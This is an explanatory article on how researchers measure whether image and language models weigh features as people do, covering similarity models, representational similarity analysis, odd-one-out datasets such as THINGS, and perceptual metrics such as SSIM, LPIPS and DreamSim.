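# Measuring whether AI models weigh features the way humans do

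## What it means to weigh features, and how similarity judgments reveal it

A feature is a property of an input that a person or an AI model can respond to, such as the colour, shape or category of an object in a picture. A feature's weight, or salience, is how much a difference in that feature changes a judged similarity, a choice or an output. Two systems can respond to the same features but weigh them differently. For more than half a century, psychologists have been estimating the weights people use. More recently, machine-learning researchers have borrowed their methods to find out whether image and language models weigh features the way people do.

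A neural network, the kind of program behind nearly all current AI models, turns each input into a list of numbers, or vector, often several hundred numbers long. This vector is the model's representation of the input. It also gives the coordinates of a point, so any two images have a distance between them, and similar images are close together. Nobody can read such a list out of a person's head, so researchers infer people's representations from their behaviour.

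### The weighted distance

Suppose objects have only two features, *red* and *food*, with a score of 1 if the object has the feature and 0 if it doesn't. A strawberry is then (1, 1), a red toy car is (1, 0) and a banana is (0, 1). The squared distance between two objects x and y is

d²(x, y) = Σ w_k (x_k − y_k)²

Here k runs over the features, x_k is the value of x on feature k, and w_k is the weight of that feature. The formula squares the difference on each feature, multiplies the square by that feature's weight, and adds up the results. Now two observers are given the same three objects. One cares mostly about food and the other mostly about colour.

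| Squared distance | Red 0.2, food 0.8 | Red 0.8, food 0.2 |
|---|---|---|
| Strawberry and toy car | 0.8 | 0.2 |
| Strawberry and banana | 0.2 | 0.8 |
| Toy car and banana | 1.0 | 1.0 |
| Odd one out | Toy car | Banana |

The odd one out is the object left over after pairing the two most similar ones. The observers disagree about it even though they have the same information and neither has made a factual mistake. A single answer shows only which weight is larger, since someone with weights of 0.49 and 0.51 would also reject the toy car. Finding out how much larger requires many judgments, on objects that differ by degrees.

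A network's feature weights show up in how widely its points spread along each feature, not in a separate list. If we multiply each coordinate by the square root of its weight, the ordinary, unweighted distance gives the same results as before. For the first observer, the strawberry moves to about (0.45, 0.89), the car to (0.45, 0) and the banana to (0, 0.89), so the points now spread twice as far along the food direction as along the red one. In real networks, the coordinates don't come with labels like "red" and a feature usually spreads across many of them, but the same principle applies to directions in the space.

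### Encoded, weighted and used

Three claims about a feature are easy to confuse. A feature is *encoded* if its value can be recovered from the representation. It is *heavily weighted* if differences in it change similarities a lot. It is *used* if changing it inside the model changes the output. If the weight on red is reduced to 0.0001, the feature is still encoded, because a sensitive enough decoder could still tell red things from the rest, but it hardly affects similarities.

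The usual tool for checking whether a feature is encoded is a linear probe, a simple classifier that learns to predict the feature from the vector. Huang and Chang (2025), in *Causality ≠ Decodability, and Vice Versa*, compared what probes could predict with what drove a model's answers. They trained a vision transformer, a network that cuts an image into patches and keeps a vector, or token, for each one. It learned to count black squares and rectangles perfectly. Then they copied tokens from the model's run on one image into its run on another and checked whether the count changed. In the final layers, a probe could predict the total count from an object's token more than 90% of the time, yet swapping those tokens didn't change the model's answer. In the middle layers, probes recovered the count poorly, but copying an object's token from a two-object image into a one-object image changed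 the answer from 1 to 2. This is one small network on an artificial task, though the pattern held across 20 pairs of images, and a single clear case is enough to show that the information a probe can find in a model's vectors can differ from the information the model uses.

Language models show a similar but less stark pattern. *Linear Representations of Hierarchical Concepts in Language Models* (2026) tested whether the relation between a concept and its parent category can be recovered from four models, and whether the directions that carry it influence the words the models predict. Two Llama models did fairly well on both counts. In Qwen3 14B, the relation was often recoverable, but the directions had only weak control over the model's words. Another technique, amnesic probing, deletes the information a probe relies on and measures how behaviour changes. *Decodability is Not Causality*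 (2026) recounts that work using this technique found that a probe's success does not necessarily reflect how much the task depends on the information. The same difficulty arises in studies of the brain. *Mechanistic Interpretability Needs a Logic of Inference* (2026) points to research in which the category of a seen object was recoverable from broad parts of the human visual system, but only some of those parts predicted how people categorized it.

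A feature's weight in a model's representations can also differ from how much the model uses it, which makes it harder to infer the model's behaviour from its similarities. *Representation biases* (Lampinen, Chan and colleagues, 2025) describes a small network that learned to answer two yes-or-no questions about the same input. One question depended on a simple feature and the other on a complicated combination of inputs. The network answered both perfectly on new examples, but in the layer just before the answers, the simple feature explained over 50% of the variance in the representations and the complicated one only around 5%.

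The group's earlier paper, *Learned feature representations are biased by complexity, learning order, position, and more* (2024), defines "explained variance" as the share of the total variation across representations that a feature's value accounts for. This is also the feature's share of the average squared distance between two randomly drawn inputs, because that average is twice the total variance. So the easy feature contributed more than half of the average squared distance and the hard feature about a twentieth. Judging by similarities, this network barely weighs the hard feature, even though its answers show that it computes both features equally reliably.

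### Shepard, Tversky and Nosofsky

The method for turning similarities into a mental map goes back to the psychologist Roger Shepard. *The Analysis of Proximities* (Shepard, 1962) describes a computer program that reconstructs the positions of points without being given the distances between them. It needs only numbers that rise or fall steadily with distance, such as ratings of likeness or how often people confuse two sounds. From these it finds coordinates for the points, using as few dimensions as it can. Psychologists call the technique multidimensional scaling.

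In the 1992 study *Representation of Colors in the Blind, Color-Blind, and Normally Sighted*, people ranked the similarities of all pairs among nine hues. The rankings from people with normal vision yielded Newton's colour circle, in which the hues follow the order of the spectrum and the two ends join. When colour-blind people looked at the colours, the circle collapsed along the red–green dimension, which means that the formula's weight on that dimension had shrunk. But when they ranked the *names* of the colours, their rankings yielded the full circle. The same person can apparently give the red–green dimension different weights when looking at colours and when thinking about colour words.

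A map like this can predict more than similarity ratings. Shepard (1987), in *Toward a universal law of generalization for psychological science*, tied distance to learning. The probability that a response learned to one thing carries over to another falls off roughly exponentially with the distance between them. In the simplest version, that probability is e^(−d). If a person has learned to reach for strawberries and puts most of the weight on food, the response carries over to the banana with probability 0.64 and to the toy car with probability 0.41. If the weights are swapped, so are the two probabilities. The basic reason to think that weights could matter in practice is that they affect how a learner responds to something new.

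Amos Tversky doubted that similarity was a distance. Distances are the same in both directions, but *Features of Similarity* (Tversky, 1977) showed that similarity often isn't. Of 69 Israeli students, 66 preferred the phrase "North Korea is similar to Red China" to its reverse. Other students rated 21 pairs of countries, and on average they rated the less prominent country as more similar to the prominent one than the reverse. Distances also obey the triangle inequality, so two things close to a third can't be very far from each other. As a counterexample, Tversky noted that Jamaica was similar to Cuba in geography and Cuba was similar to Russia in politics, but Jamaica and Russia were not similar at all.

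In place of the map Tversky proposed the contrast model, which treats each object as a set of features:

S(a, b) = θf(A ∩ B) − αf(A − B) − βf(B − A)

The similarity of a to b goes up with the features they share and down with the features that only one of them has. The function f measures how salient a set of features is, so the model still weights features even though it isn't geometric. The asymmetry comes from α and β. Tversky argued that people focus on the subject of a comparison, so its distinctive features count for more (α is larger than β). Similarity therefore drops less when the subject is the country with fewer salient features of its own.

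Tversky also objected that similarity depends on context. When students chose which of Sweden, Hungary and Poland was most like Austria, 49% picked Sweden and 36% picked Hungary. When Norway replaced Poland, Sweden dropped to 14% and Hungary rose to 60%. Tversky argued that the swap changes how people group the countries, and that they give more weight to the features that define the groups.

This demonstration has not held up well. FORRT's *Features of similarity*, an entry in an online atlas of replications, records a 2014 attempt by Evers and Lakens with mixed results. They found an average effect of 4.75%, but this shrank to 0.41%, which was not statistically significant, once they accounted for the possibility that the extra country simply takes votes from the option it resembles. This could explain much of Tversky's own result. If we combine Norway's votes with Sweden's, and Poland's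 with Hungary's, the Nordic share falls only from 49% to 40%.

The broader claim about context is better supported. In *Similarity in context*, Goldstone, Medin and Halberstadt (1997) found that people reliably make circular judgments, rating a target as more similar to A than to B, more similar to B than to C, and more similar to C than to A. No fixed set of distances can produce these judgments, so something in the judgment must shift from one comparison to the next.

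Robert Nosofsky's answer, in 1986, was to keep the map but let it change shape. Geometric similarity can match human judgments very well if each dimension gets a weight that depends on the context, as Born, Neuhäuser and colleagues (2026) summarize his answer in *Context Sensitivity Improves Human-Machine Visual Alignment*. These attention weights are the w_k in the formula. Attending to a dimension stretches the space along it, and ignoring a dimension shrinks it. This explains the Jamaica, Cuba and Russia example, since a person can stretch geography for one comparison and politics for the next. The weights can't produce asymmetry, because swapping x and y leaves (x_k − y_k)² unchanged whatever the weights are, and current models of similarity mostly still don't address that problem.

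### Why researchers ask for similarities and not for weights

Tversky's study of vehicles suggests that similarity ratings reveal which features matter to people better than asking them directly, though asking is much quicker. One group of students rated the similarity of all 66 pairs among 12 vehicles, from buses to sleds, and another group listed each vehicle's characteristic features, 324 in all. Counting shared and distinctive features predicted the ratings with a correlation of 0.72. The correlation rose to 0.87 after taking account of how many people mentioned each feature, and to 0.94 when the weights were derived from the similarity ratings themselves. The 0.94 isn't a fair comparison, because those weights were derived from the same ratings they were used to predict. Still, Tversky's explanation for the gap is convincing: people may mention a feature often because it is easy to name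 or recall, even if it has little effect on how similar things seem to them.

A further obstacle with models is that a person's mental space and a network's vectors don't share axes, or even a number of dimensions, so there is no "food" coordinate in one to compare with a "food" coordinate in the other. Similarity judgments avoid this problem because whether the strawberry is closer to the banana than to the toy car is a question that makes sense in any space, whatever its coordinates mean. Sucholutsky and Griffiths (2023), in *Alignment with human representations supports robust few-shot learning*, build their measure from such questions and score two systems by how often they give the same answer. Picking the odd one out of three is a similar task.

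Similarity judgments give only indirect evidence of feature weights. Each judgment mixes the effects of every feature, so researchers have to work backwards to the separate weights. If Nosofsky was right, the weights they recover also apply only to the task and context in which the judgments were made.

### Two meanings of "alignment"

In most writing about AI, "alignment" means *value alignment*, which is an AI system's pursuing what people want or value. In research on similarity, it means *representational alignment*, which is agreement between two systems on which inputs are similar. Sucholutsky and Griffiths use "human-aligned" in this second sense, so a model they describe that way may still have goals that conflict with what people want.

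Shared representations and shared values may still be connected. Sucholutsky and Griffiths regard representing the world in the same way as a precursor to expressing common values, and they imagine a sixteenth-century alchemist meeting a modern chemist. Both know the same materials intimately, but they would struggle to explain their values to each other or to draw the same lesson from an experiment they watched together. The comparison is helpful, but it isn't evidence about AI systems. It supports only the limited conclusion that shared representations could be necessary for shared values but far from sufficient.

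Whether it is harmful for a model to weigh features differently from people is an empirical question. Sucholutsky and Griffiths note that many models with low representational alignment classify images very well. Weighing features differently might sometimes even make a model better. Whether training on human judgments fixes the mismatch is a separate question, because a model's similarity judgments could come to match people's while the same features still drive its outputs.

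## Comparing similarity structures: RSA and the odd-one-out task

Researchers mainly use two methods to compare how similar items are to people and to a network. Representational similarity analysis (RSA) measures the similarity of every pair of items in each system and correlates the two sets of measurements. In the odd-one-out task, each system picks the odd one out from three items at a time, and researchers count how often the two choices match.

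### Correlating two similarity matrices

RSA comes from neuroscience, where researchers needed a way to compare brain recordings with computer models without knowing which unit of a model corresponds to which neuron or patch of tissue. In *Representational similarity analysis*, Kriegeskorte, Mur and Bandettini (2008) proposed measuring how much the responses to any two items differ within each system, then comparing these differences across systems. The same method works for two people, two species, or a person and a network.

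In RSA, researchers show the same items to both systems. For each system, they build a matrix with a row and a column for every item, where each cell holds the dissimilarity of two items. The lower half of the matrix repeats the upper half, and the diagonal only compares items with themselves, so researchers list only the cells above the diagonal. They then correlate the two systems' lists.

Four items make six pairs. Suppose a person and two models each rank the pairs from most similar (1) to least similar (6):

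| Pair | Person | Model A | Model B |
|---|---|---|---|
| Red toy car and fire engine | 1 | 2 | 1 |
| Strawberry and banana | 2 | 1 | 4 |
| Strawberry and red toy car | 3 | 3 | 2 |
| Strawberry and fire engine | 4 | 4 | 3 |
| Banana and red toy car | 5 | 6 | 5 |
| Banana and fire engine | 6 | 5 | 6 |

Spearman's rank correlation is 1 − 6Σd²/(n(n² − 1)), where d is the difference between the two ranks of a pair and n is the number of pairs. For model A the squared differences add up to 4, so the correlation is 1 − 24/210, or 0.886. For model B they add up to 6, and the correlation is 0.829.

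Model A only swaps neighbouring ranks. Model B puts the strawberry closer to the two red vehicles than to the banana, as an observer would if they cared more about colour than about food. Model B's score is still barely lower than model A's, because one correlation covers all six pairs. The matrix is more informative than the score. Nili, Wingfield and colleagues (2014), in *A Toolbox for Representational Similarity Analysis*, describe the matrix as capturing which distinctions a representation emphasizes and which it de-emphasizes. In this example, the strawberry–banana cell is enough to find where model B departs from the person.

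### What the score depends on

Before running RSA on a network, a researcher has to choose how to measure the dissimilarity of two vectors. Euclidean (straight-line) distance counts differences in the overall strength of a response, but cosine similarity ignores them because it depends only on the angle between the vectors. If one vector is twice another, the Euclidean distance between them can be large, but their cosine similarity is 1, the maximum. *Similarity of Neural Network Models* (Klabunde, Schumacher and colleagues, 2023) gives the general rule that if a transformation of the vectors leaves the similarity matrix unchanged, it leaves the final score unchanged too.

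This rule matters for the study of feature weights because a weight is a stretch of the space along some direction, and stretching doesn't affect some measures. SVCCA, for example, finds combinations of units in one network that correlate with combinations in another. Its score stays the same under any invertible linear transformation, according to *Universality and individuality in neural dynamics across large populations of recurrent networks*, a 2019 comparison of the two measures. Stretching is such a transformation, so a measure with this property can't distinguish a network that weighs colour heavily from one that barely weighs it.

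The other measure in that comparison is centered kernel alignment (CKA), which Kornblith, Norouzi and colleagues (2019), in *Similarity of Neural Network Representations Revisited*, introduced for comparing neural networks with each other. CKA ignores rotations of the space and changes of overall scale, but it does respond to stretching in one direction. Let X and Y be the two systems' responses, with one row per item and one column per unit, after subtracting each column's average. The simplest version of the measure is then

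CKA(X, Y) = ‖XᵀY‖² / (‖XᵀX‖ ‖YᵀY‖)

where the double bars mean the square root of the sum of all squared entries. The score runs from 0 to 1.

CKA and RSA are nearly the same method, although they look different and different research communities use them. Williams (2025), in *An Equivalence Between Representational Similarity Analysis and Centered Kernel Alignment*, showed that RSA becomes this version of CKA when the researcher uses squared Euclidean distances, centers each matrix so that its rows and columns sum to zero, and compares the matrices by cosine similarity instead of rank correlation.

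These choices can change the result completely. Suppose one system places three items on a line at 1, −1 and 0, and another places them at 1, 1 and −2. The squared distances between the items are 4, 1 and 1 in the first system and 0, 9 and 9 in the second. The cosine similarity of these two lists is 0.33, CKA is 0, and the ordinary (Pearson) correlation is −1. Williams points out that 0.33 is the lowest this cosine similarity can be for three points in a plane, so here it indicates no agreement.

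The last choice, between Pearson and rank correlation, depends on how much we trust the exact distances. Rank correlation uses only their order, so if a model's distances were exactly the squares of a person's, it would still be 1, while the Pearson correlation would be lower. *Generalized Shape Metrics on Neural Representations* (Williams, Kunz and colleagues, 2021) notes that the original proposal for RSA used Spearman's rank correlation. That seems sensible for human judgments, which have no natural unit.

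### Three ways to collect human similarities

The oldest method is to ask people to rate the similarity of each pair of items on a scale, as Tversky did with vehicles. This quickly becomes impractical because the number of pairs grows with the square of the number of items. 12 vehicles make 66 pairs, and 1,854 objects make 1.7 million. Muttenthaler, Dippel and colleagues (2022) also note in *Human Alignment of Neural Network Representations* that ratings work only if people use the scale in the same way and can consciously tell how similar two things seem to them.

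In the multi-arrangement task, people drag pictures around a screen until the distances between them reflect their similarities. This is much faster, because placing one picture sets its distance from all the others. Muttenthaler and colleagues used two datasets of this kind, each from 20 people, and the one with 118 images covers 6,903 pairs. The drawback is that a person who wants to place a strawberry by colour, by size and by whether it is food has to show three features on a two-dimensional screen. Researchers can reduce the problem by having people arrange many different subsets of the pictures and pooling the results, but this uses up some of the time saved.

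The third method is to show three items and ask for the odd one out. The question needs no scale or numbers, and people can answer it in a few seconds. The third item always provides some context for the other two, but averaging over many different third items gives a similarity that doesn't depend on any one of them. However, each answer carries very little information, and there are many questions to ask, since 1,854 objects form 1.06 billion possible triplets.

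Researchers need far fewer if a moderate number of dimensions can account for the similarities. Studdiford, Rogers and colleagues (2025), in *Uncovering the Computational Ingredients of Human-Like Representations in Large Language Models*, estimate that n items in d dimensions require n × d × log₂(n) triplets. For their 128 objects and 30 dimensions, that is about 26,900 of the 341,376 possible triplets. For 1,854 objects and 66 dimensions, it is about 1.3 million, or roughly one in 800.

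Studdiford and colleagues used triplets to compare people with 77 language models. They asked each model, in words, 35,000 questions about which of two objects was more similar to a third. They did this rather than read out the models' vectors because there is no general way to know which part of a language model holds its knowledge of concepts. A question with a fixed reference item has only two possible answers, so random guessing matches people's answers half the time, compared with a third of the time when any of the three items could be the odd one out. The researchers found that the two forms of the task lead to comparable similarity structures.

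### The THINGS data

Much of the evidence on image models rests on a single collection of odd-one-out judgments. Hebart, Contier and colleagues (2023) published these 4.70 million judgments, from 12,340 people, in *THINGS-data, a multimodal collection of large-scale datasets for investigating object representations*. People judged pictures of 1,854 objects, with one picture per object. The list of objects is meant to cover the things that have everyday names in American English.

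Participants on Amazon Mechanical Turk, an online marketplace for small paid tasks, saw three photographs side by side and clicked on the odd one out. The instructions told them to focus on the object but left them to decide which features made one object the odd one out. They earned $0.10 for every 20 choices, and the median choice took 2.8 seconds. At that rate, the 5.5 million choices originally collected cost about $28,000 in payments to participants, and one answer to every possible triplet would have cost about $5.3 million. Hebart and colleagues threw out about 15% of the choices, which came from people who clicked too fast, answered too repetitively or reported more than three different ages.

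They drew the triplets at random, so that each pair of objects appeared about eight times, usually with a different third object each time. Random sampling avoids favouring any particular kind of comparison, but three objects picked at random rarely include two fruits, let alone three. Most questions therefore come down to which two things are of the same general sort. Muttenthaler, Linhardt and colleagues (2023), in *Improving neural network representations using human similarity judgments*, describe the choices as reflecting mainly broad categories and not fine-grained features. The data should show fairly well how much people care about the difference between food and vehicles, but they contain far less evidence on how much colour counts when someone compares a strawberry with a cherry and a banana.

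### From similarities to choices

People disagree about many triplets, so a model of their choices has to predict probabilities. The standard rule is the softmax, which raises e to the power of each pair's similarity and divides by the total. For images i, j and k,

p(i and j go together) = e^(S_ij) / (e^(S_ij) + e^(S_ik) + e^(S_jk))

where S_ij is the similarity of i and j, and the remaining image k is the odd one out. Suppose the similarity of the strawberry and the banana is 2, that of the strawberry and the toy car is 1, and that of the banana and the toy car is 0. The three exponentials are 7.39, 2.72 and 1, which add up to 11.11. The rule then predicts that people will reject the toy car with probability 0.67, the banana with probability 0.24 and the strawberry with probability 0.09.

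Only the gaps between the similarities affect the probabilities, so values of 12, 11 and 10 would give the same three probabilities. Halving the gaps makes the choices more random, with probabilities of 0.51, 0.31 and 0.19. In *Model-Behavior Alignment under Flexible Evaluation*, Avitan and Golan (2025) control this randomness by dividing all the similarities by a number called the temperature before applying the rule. Raising the temperature makes the choices more random without changing which answer is most likely.

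Researchers usually score a network on the task without using the probabilities. In their 2022 study, Muttenthaler and colleagues took a network's vectors for the three images, computed the cosine similarity of each pair, and counted the image outside the most similar pair as the network's choice. Odd-one-out accuracy is the share of triplets on which this choice matches the human one, and guessing would get a third of them right. Researchers also have to choose which layer to take the vectors from. For networks trained to label photographs, Muttenthaler and colleagues tried each of the last two layers and reported the better result.

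### The noise ceiling

A model shouldn't be expected to reach 100% agreement with people, because people disagree with each other on some triplets. Given a cat, a dog and a candelabra, almost everyone would pick the candelabra as the odd one out, but a knife, a table and a candelabra could divide people. If 30 people judge a triplet and split 20, 6 and 4, a model that gives one answer per triplet can agree with at most 20 of them, or 67%. The noise ceiling is the average of this maximum over many triplets.

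To estimate the ceiling, Hebart and colleagues had many people judge the same 1,000 triplets, then repeated this with other sets of triplets to check that data quality stayed stable. The ceilings ranged from 67.67% to 68.91%. Muttenthaler and colleagues use 67.22%, which comes from an earlier release of the data with 25 answers per triplet.

The calculation slightly overestimates the ceiling, as Hebart and colleagues acknowledge, because it uses the same votes to identify the most popular answer and to measure its popularity. If 25 people guessed at random, the most popular answer would get a little over 40% of their votes on average, not 33%. Avitan and Golan avoid this bias by checking whether each person's answer matches the majority choice of the other 29. Their ceiling is 67.8%, so the bias seems to make little difference here.

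Chance accuracy is 33% and the ceiling is about 67%, so the usable range is only about 34 points. A model with 50% accuracy is therefore halfway between guessing and the best possible score.

Hebart and colleagues also showed some people the same triplet twice, 16 to 20 triplets apart, and their answers were consistent 86.34% of the time. This is an upper limit, because some participants may have remembered their first answer. Still, the gap between 86% and 68% is large, and the most likely explanation is that people differ in how they weigh features and that each person's weighting is fairly stable. Researchers who ask whether a model weighs features "the way humans do" nearly always compare it with a crowd average, which many people in the crowd would also fail to match.

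### Turning choices into named dimensions

An accuracy score doesn't show which features people used. To find out, Hebart and colleagues used a method called sparse positive similarity embedding (SPoSE). It gives every object a list of numbers, predicts people's choices from them, and adjusts the numbers until the predictions are as good as possible.

The procedure starts by giving each object 90 random numbers between 0 and 1. The similarity of two objects is their dot product, which is calculated by multiplying their numbers dimension by dimension and adding up the results. The softmax rule turns the similarities into predicted choices, and the program changes the numbers step by step to make people's actual choices more probable. Throughout, no number can be negative, and a penalty on the size of the numbers pushes most of them towards zero. At the end, the program deletes any dimension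 on which no object scores at least 0.1.

In a two-dimensional example, the strawberry scores 1.41 on food and 1 on red, the banana 1.41 and 0, and the toy car 0 and 1. The dot products are then 2 for the strawberry and banana, 1 for the strawberry and car, and 0 for the banana and car. These match the similarities in the worked case above, so people should reject the car about two-thirds of the time. If the nonzero food scores dropped to 1 and the nonzero red scores rose to 1.41, people would reject the banana that often instead.

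The constraints make the dimensions readable. Without them, we could rotate the space and get the same dot products from different numbers, so there would be no reason to read any particular axis as "food". Requiring non-negative numbers rules out most rotations. *Dimensions Underlying the Representational Alignment of Deep Neural Networks with Humans* (Mahner, Muttenthaler and colleagues, 2024) explains that this requirement also stops dimensions from cancelling each other out. The push towards zero reflects the idea that each object has only a few notable properties.

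An object's score on a dimension reflects both how much of the property the object has and how much that property counts. A strawberry's food score of 1.41 is higher than its red score because food matters more to the choices, not because a strawberry is more of a food than it is red. To compare dimensions, researchers add up each dimension's scores over all the objects, as Hebart and colleagues did to rank theirs. A total can be large because the feature counts heavily or because very many objects have it, so it is only a rough guide to feature weight.

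Because the result depends somewhat on the random starting numbers, Hebart and colleagues ran the program 72 times and kept the most reproducible solution, which had 66 dimensions. One of the authors named the dimensions by looking at the pictures that scored highest on each. The same author's labels for an earlier version with 49 dimensions mostly agreed with those that participants gave. Some dimensions describe what an object is for or what kind of thing it is, such as *animal-related*, and others describe how it looks, such as *colorful*.

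The 66 dimensions predict 64.1% of choices that the program hasn't seen, only a few points below the ceiling. The earlier version, which used 1.46 million judgments, reached 64.6%, so tripling the data did not improve overall accuracy. Finer detail did improve. The new dimensions separated *plant-related* from *green*, which the old ones had mixed together. They also better predicted similarities within categories, such as animals or vehicles, in seven of eight other datasets, although the average gain in correlation was only 0.041.

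A more recent method, Variational Interpretable Concept Embeddings (VICE), has the same aim and also looks for sparse dimensions. It differs mainly in being approximately Bayesian, which means it estimates a range of plausible values for each number instead of a single best value. Muttenthaler and colleagues report that its accuracy on THINGS is also about 64%. Both methods learn a list of numbers for each picture in the dataset and can't produce one for a picture outside it, so neither is a model of vision.

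Mahner and colleagues applied the same approach to VGG-16, a widely studied image classifier. They used the dot products of its vectors to pick the odd one out in 20 million triplets, then applied a VICE-type method to these choices and to human ones. This produced 70 dimensions for the network and 68 for people, which they could compare by name and by importance. This comes closer than any single score to measuring feature weights directly, though it still depends on people being able to recognize what each dimension stands for.

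Embeddings also connect the odd-one-out task to RSA. Hebart and colleagues define the similarity of two objects as the probability that people would put them together, averaged over all 1,852 possible third objects. No one could collect enough answers to measure this for every pair, so they use the embedding to predict the missing ones. Researchers can then correlate the resulting similarity matrix for all 1,854 objects with the matrix of any model or brain region.

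### How much fitting to allow

The comparisons so far are zero-shot, meaning they use a network's vectors without adjusting them to human data. Many studies do adjust the vectors first, and how much they adjust them changes what the score means.

The adjustment multiplies every vector by a matrix W before computing the similarities. If X holds the network's vectors, one row per image, the new similarity matrix is S = (XW)(XW)ᵀ. Avitan and Golan compared four degrees of freedom in choosing W. For a layer of 1,000 units they work out as follows:

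| Form of W | Numbers to fit | Effect |
|---|---|---|
| Identity matrix (zero-shot) | 0 | Leaves the vectors as they are |
| Diagonal matrix | 1,000 | Gives each unit its own weight |
| 1,000 × 10 matrix | 10,000 | Replaces the units with ten mixtures of them |
| Full 1,000 × 1,000 matrix | 1,000,000 | Stretches, shrinks or mixes any directions |

The diagonal matrix reweights the network's units, not its features, although its entries resemble the w_k of the weighted distance. For example, a network might have two units, one computing red plus food and the other red minus food. The strawberry is then (2, 0), the toy car (1, 1) and the banana (1, −1). Whatever weights we give the two units, the strawberry stays exactly as far from the car as from the banana. So no diagonal matrix can give food more weight than colour, even though the network encodes both perfectly. A full matrix can, because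 it can add and subtract the units to recover red and food before scaling either one.

To find a full matrix, Muttenthaler and colleagues search for the W that makes people's choices most probable under the softmax rule, with a penalty on large entries. Because W can have up to a million numbers to fit, it could match the choices used for fitting without predicting new ones. They therefore divide the objects into two groups, fit W on triplets from one group and measure accuracy on triplets from the other. Dividing only the triplets wouldn't be enough, since the same object could then appear in both groups. Strongly penalizing large entries can reduce accuracy below the zero-shot level, so Avitan and Golan instead penalize departures from a multiple of the identity matrix. With this penalty, W does little more than rescale the vectors unless other changes better predict people's choices.

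Avitan and Golan tested 20 vision models this way, and each extra degree of freedom raised accuracy. With the full matrix, several models came close to the noise ceiling and none was significantly better than all the others, so flexible fitting can hide real differences between models.

Zero-shot accuracy depends on the weight a network already gives each feature. Accuracy after a full linear fit depends on whether a linear transformation can recover the features people use, whatever weight the network originally gave them. A network that weighed colour and food in exactly the opposite way from people could do badly zero-shot and perfectly after fitting. A high fitted score is therefore good evidence that a network encodes the features that matter to people, but weak evidence that it weighs them as people do.

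## Perceptual metrics and tests that set one cue against another

A perceptual metric is a formula or network that gives a number for how different an image looks from the original after, for example, compression or sharpening. Each metric explicitly sets how much each kind of visual difference should count. Other tests use a model's behaviour to infer how much weight it gives each feature, for example by showing it an object whose shape suggests one label and whose surface suggests another.

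### Pixel error and SSIM

The simplest metric is pixel error, which squares the difference at each pixel and takes the average. Each pixel counts equally, regardless of its neighbours. Shifting a pattern of vertical black and white stripes, each one pixel wide, sideways by one pixel produces the largest possible error, although the two pictures look the same. Zhang, Isola and colleagues (2018), in *The Unreasonable Effectiveness of Deep Features as a Perceptual Metric*, point out that blurring, by contrast, greatly changes how an image looks but causes only a small pixel error.

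The structural similarity index (SSIM), which dates from 2004, compares small patches instead of single pixels. For two patches x and y,

SSIM(x, y) = (2μ_xμ_y + c₁)(2σ_xy + c₂) / ((μ_x² + μ_y² + c₁)(σ_x² + σ_y² + c₂))

where μ is a patch's average brightness, σ² is its variance, σ_xy is the covariance of the two patches, and c₁ and c₂ are small constants that prevent division by zero. Identical patches score 1. Suppose a patch has an average brightness of 100 and a standard deviation of 20. Making every pixel brighter by 50 gives an SSIM of about 0.92. Moving each pixel up or down by 50 at random gives about 0.24. The pixel error is the same in both cases, so SSIM puts much less weight on overall brightness and much more on the pattern of light and dark. It still compares pixels in matching positions, however, so the shifted stripes defeat it too.

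### LPIPS and the BAPPS patches

Zhang and colleagues replaced pixels with the activations of a neural network. Their metric, Learned Perceptual Image Patch Similarity (LPIPS), runs both patches through a network that already classifies photographs. Each layer l produces a grid of H_l × W_l positions, with a list of numbers at each position. Each number in the list belongs to one channel, which responds to the same pattern wherever it appears. The distance is

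d(x, x₀) = Σ_l (1 / H_l W_l) Σ_h,w ‖w_l ⊙ (ŷ^l_hw − ŷ^l_0hw)‖²

Here ŷ^l_hw is the list for patch x at position (h, w), scaled to length 1, and ŷ^l_0hw is the same for x₀. The formula subtracts one list from the other, multiplies each channel's difference by its learned weight in w_l, then squares and adds the results. It then averages over positions and sums over layers. This is the weighted distance again, except that the weight is squared too, so a channel with a weight of 0.5 counts a quarter as much as one with a weight of 1. For the classifier VGG there are 1,472 such weights. They apply to channels, not features, so like a diagonal matrix they can't separate features that share the same channels.

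To test and train the metric, Zhang and colleagues collected a dataset called BAPPS, with 484,000 human choices. People saw a 64 × 64 pixel patch and two distorted versions of it, and chose the version closer to the original. The distortions included noise, blur, colour shifts, warping and compression, as well as the outputs of real programs for tasks such as sharpening and colourizing. The researchers kept the patches small so that people would judge low-level appearance rather than what the picture showed.

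A metric's score is its average agreement with individual choices. With no learned weights, the activations of AlexNet, a classifier from 2012, scored 68.9% and those of VGG 67.0%. Pixel error scored 63.2% and SSIM 63.1%. People scored 73.9%, but a metric could exceed this by always picking the version most people prefer. If four out of five people prefer one version, a metric that picks it scores 80%, whereas a randomly chosen person would be expected to score 0.8² + 0.2², or 68%.

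Most of the improvement over pixel error comes from the network's existing features. On the outputs of real programs, learning the channel weights added only 0.3 to 1.5 points, depending on the network. Retraining the whole network on the human choices made it worse at judging those outputs.

### Do better classifiers make better metrics?

Zhang and colleagues concluded that the better a set of features is at recognizing objects, the better it predicts perceived similarity. Kumar, Houlsby and colleagues tested this in *Do better ImageNet classifiers assess perceptual similarity better?* (2022), using 722 networks trained to label photographs from ImageNet, a standard collection with 1,000 categories. They found that agreement with people on BAPPS first rises with accuracy, peaks in networks that label only 20% to 40% of images correctly, and then falls. ResNet-18, with an accuracy of 52.0%,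 scored 68.5 on BAPPS, while EfficientNet-B5, with an accuracy of 66.3%, scored 67.2. In their standard form, all the modern networks scored below AlexNet.

Kumar and Cubuk (2022) found in *Do Modern ImageNet Classifiers Accurately Predict Perceptual Similarity?* that stopping training early raised ResNet-200's score from 67.6 to 69.5. A shallow network, also stopped early, reached 70.2, which matched the best earlier networks trained on BAPPS itself.

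Kumar and colleagues couldn't identify the cause of this result. They checked whether good classifiers learn to ignore blur and noise, which don't change what an object is, but found no correlation between a network's sensitivity to distortions and its score. The differences in score are small. About three points separate EfficientNet-B5 from the best network, and even an untrained network scores 64.3. The result is good evidence that better classification doesn't automatically bring more human-like perception of small distortions, but weak evidence about anything larger than a 64-pixel patch.

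### DreamSim and NIGHTS

BAPPS covers low-level distortions, and judgements of the THINGS triplets depend mostly on broad categories. In *DreamSim*, Fu, Tamir and colleagues (2023) studied differences between these two levels, such as pose, layout, colour and the number of objects. They used an image generator to make 100,000 triplets, each with a reference image and two variations, all from the same prompt, such as "An image of a" followed by a category name. People chose the variation that looked more like the reference. Over ten rounds of judging, the researchers dropped any triplet as soon as people disagreed about it, and kept only those with at least six valid votes. The final dataset, NIGHTS, contains 20,019 triplets.

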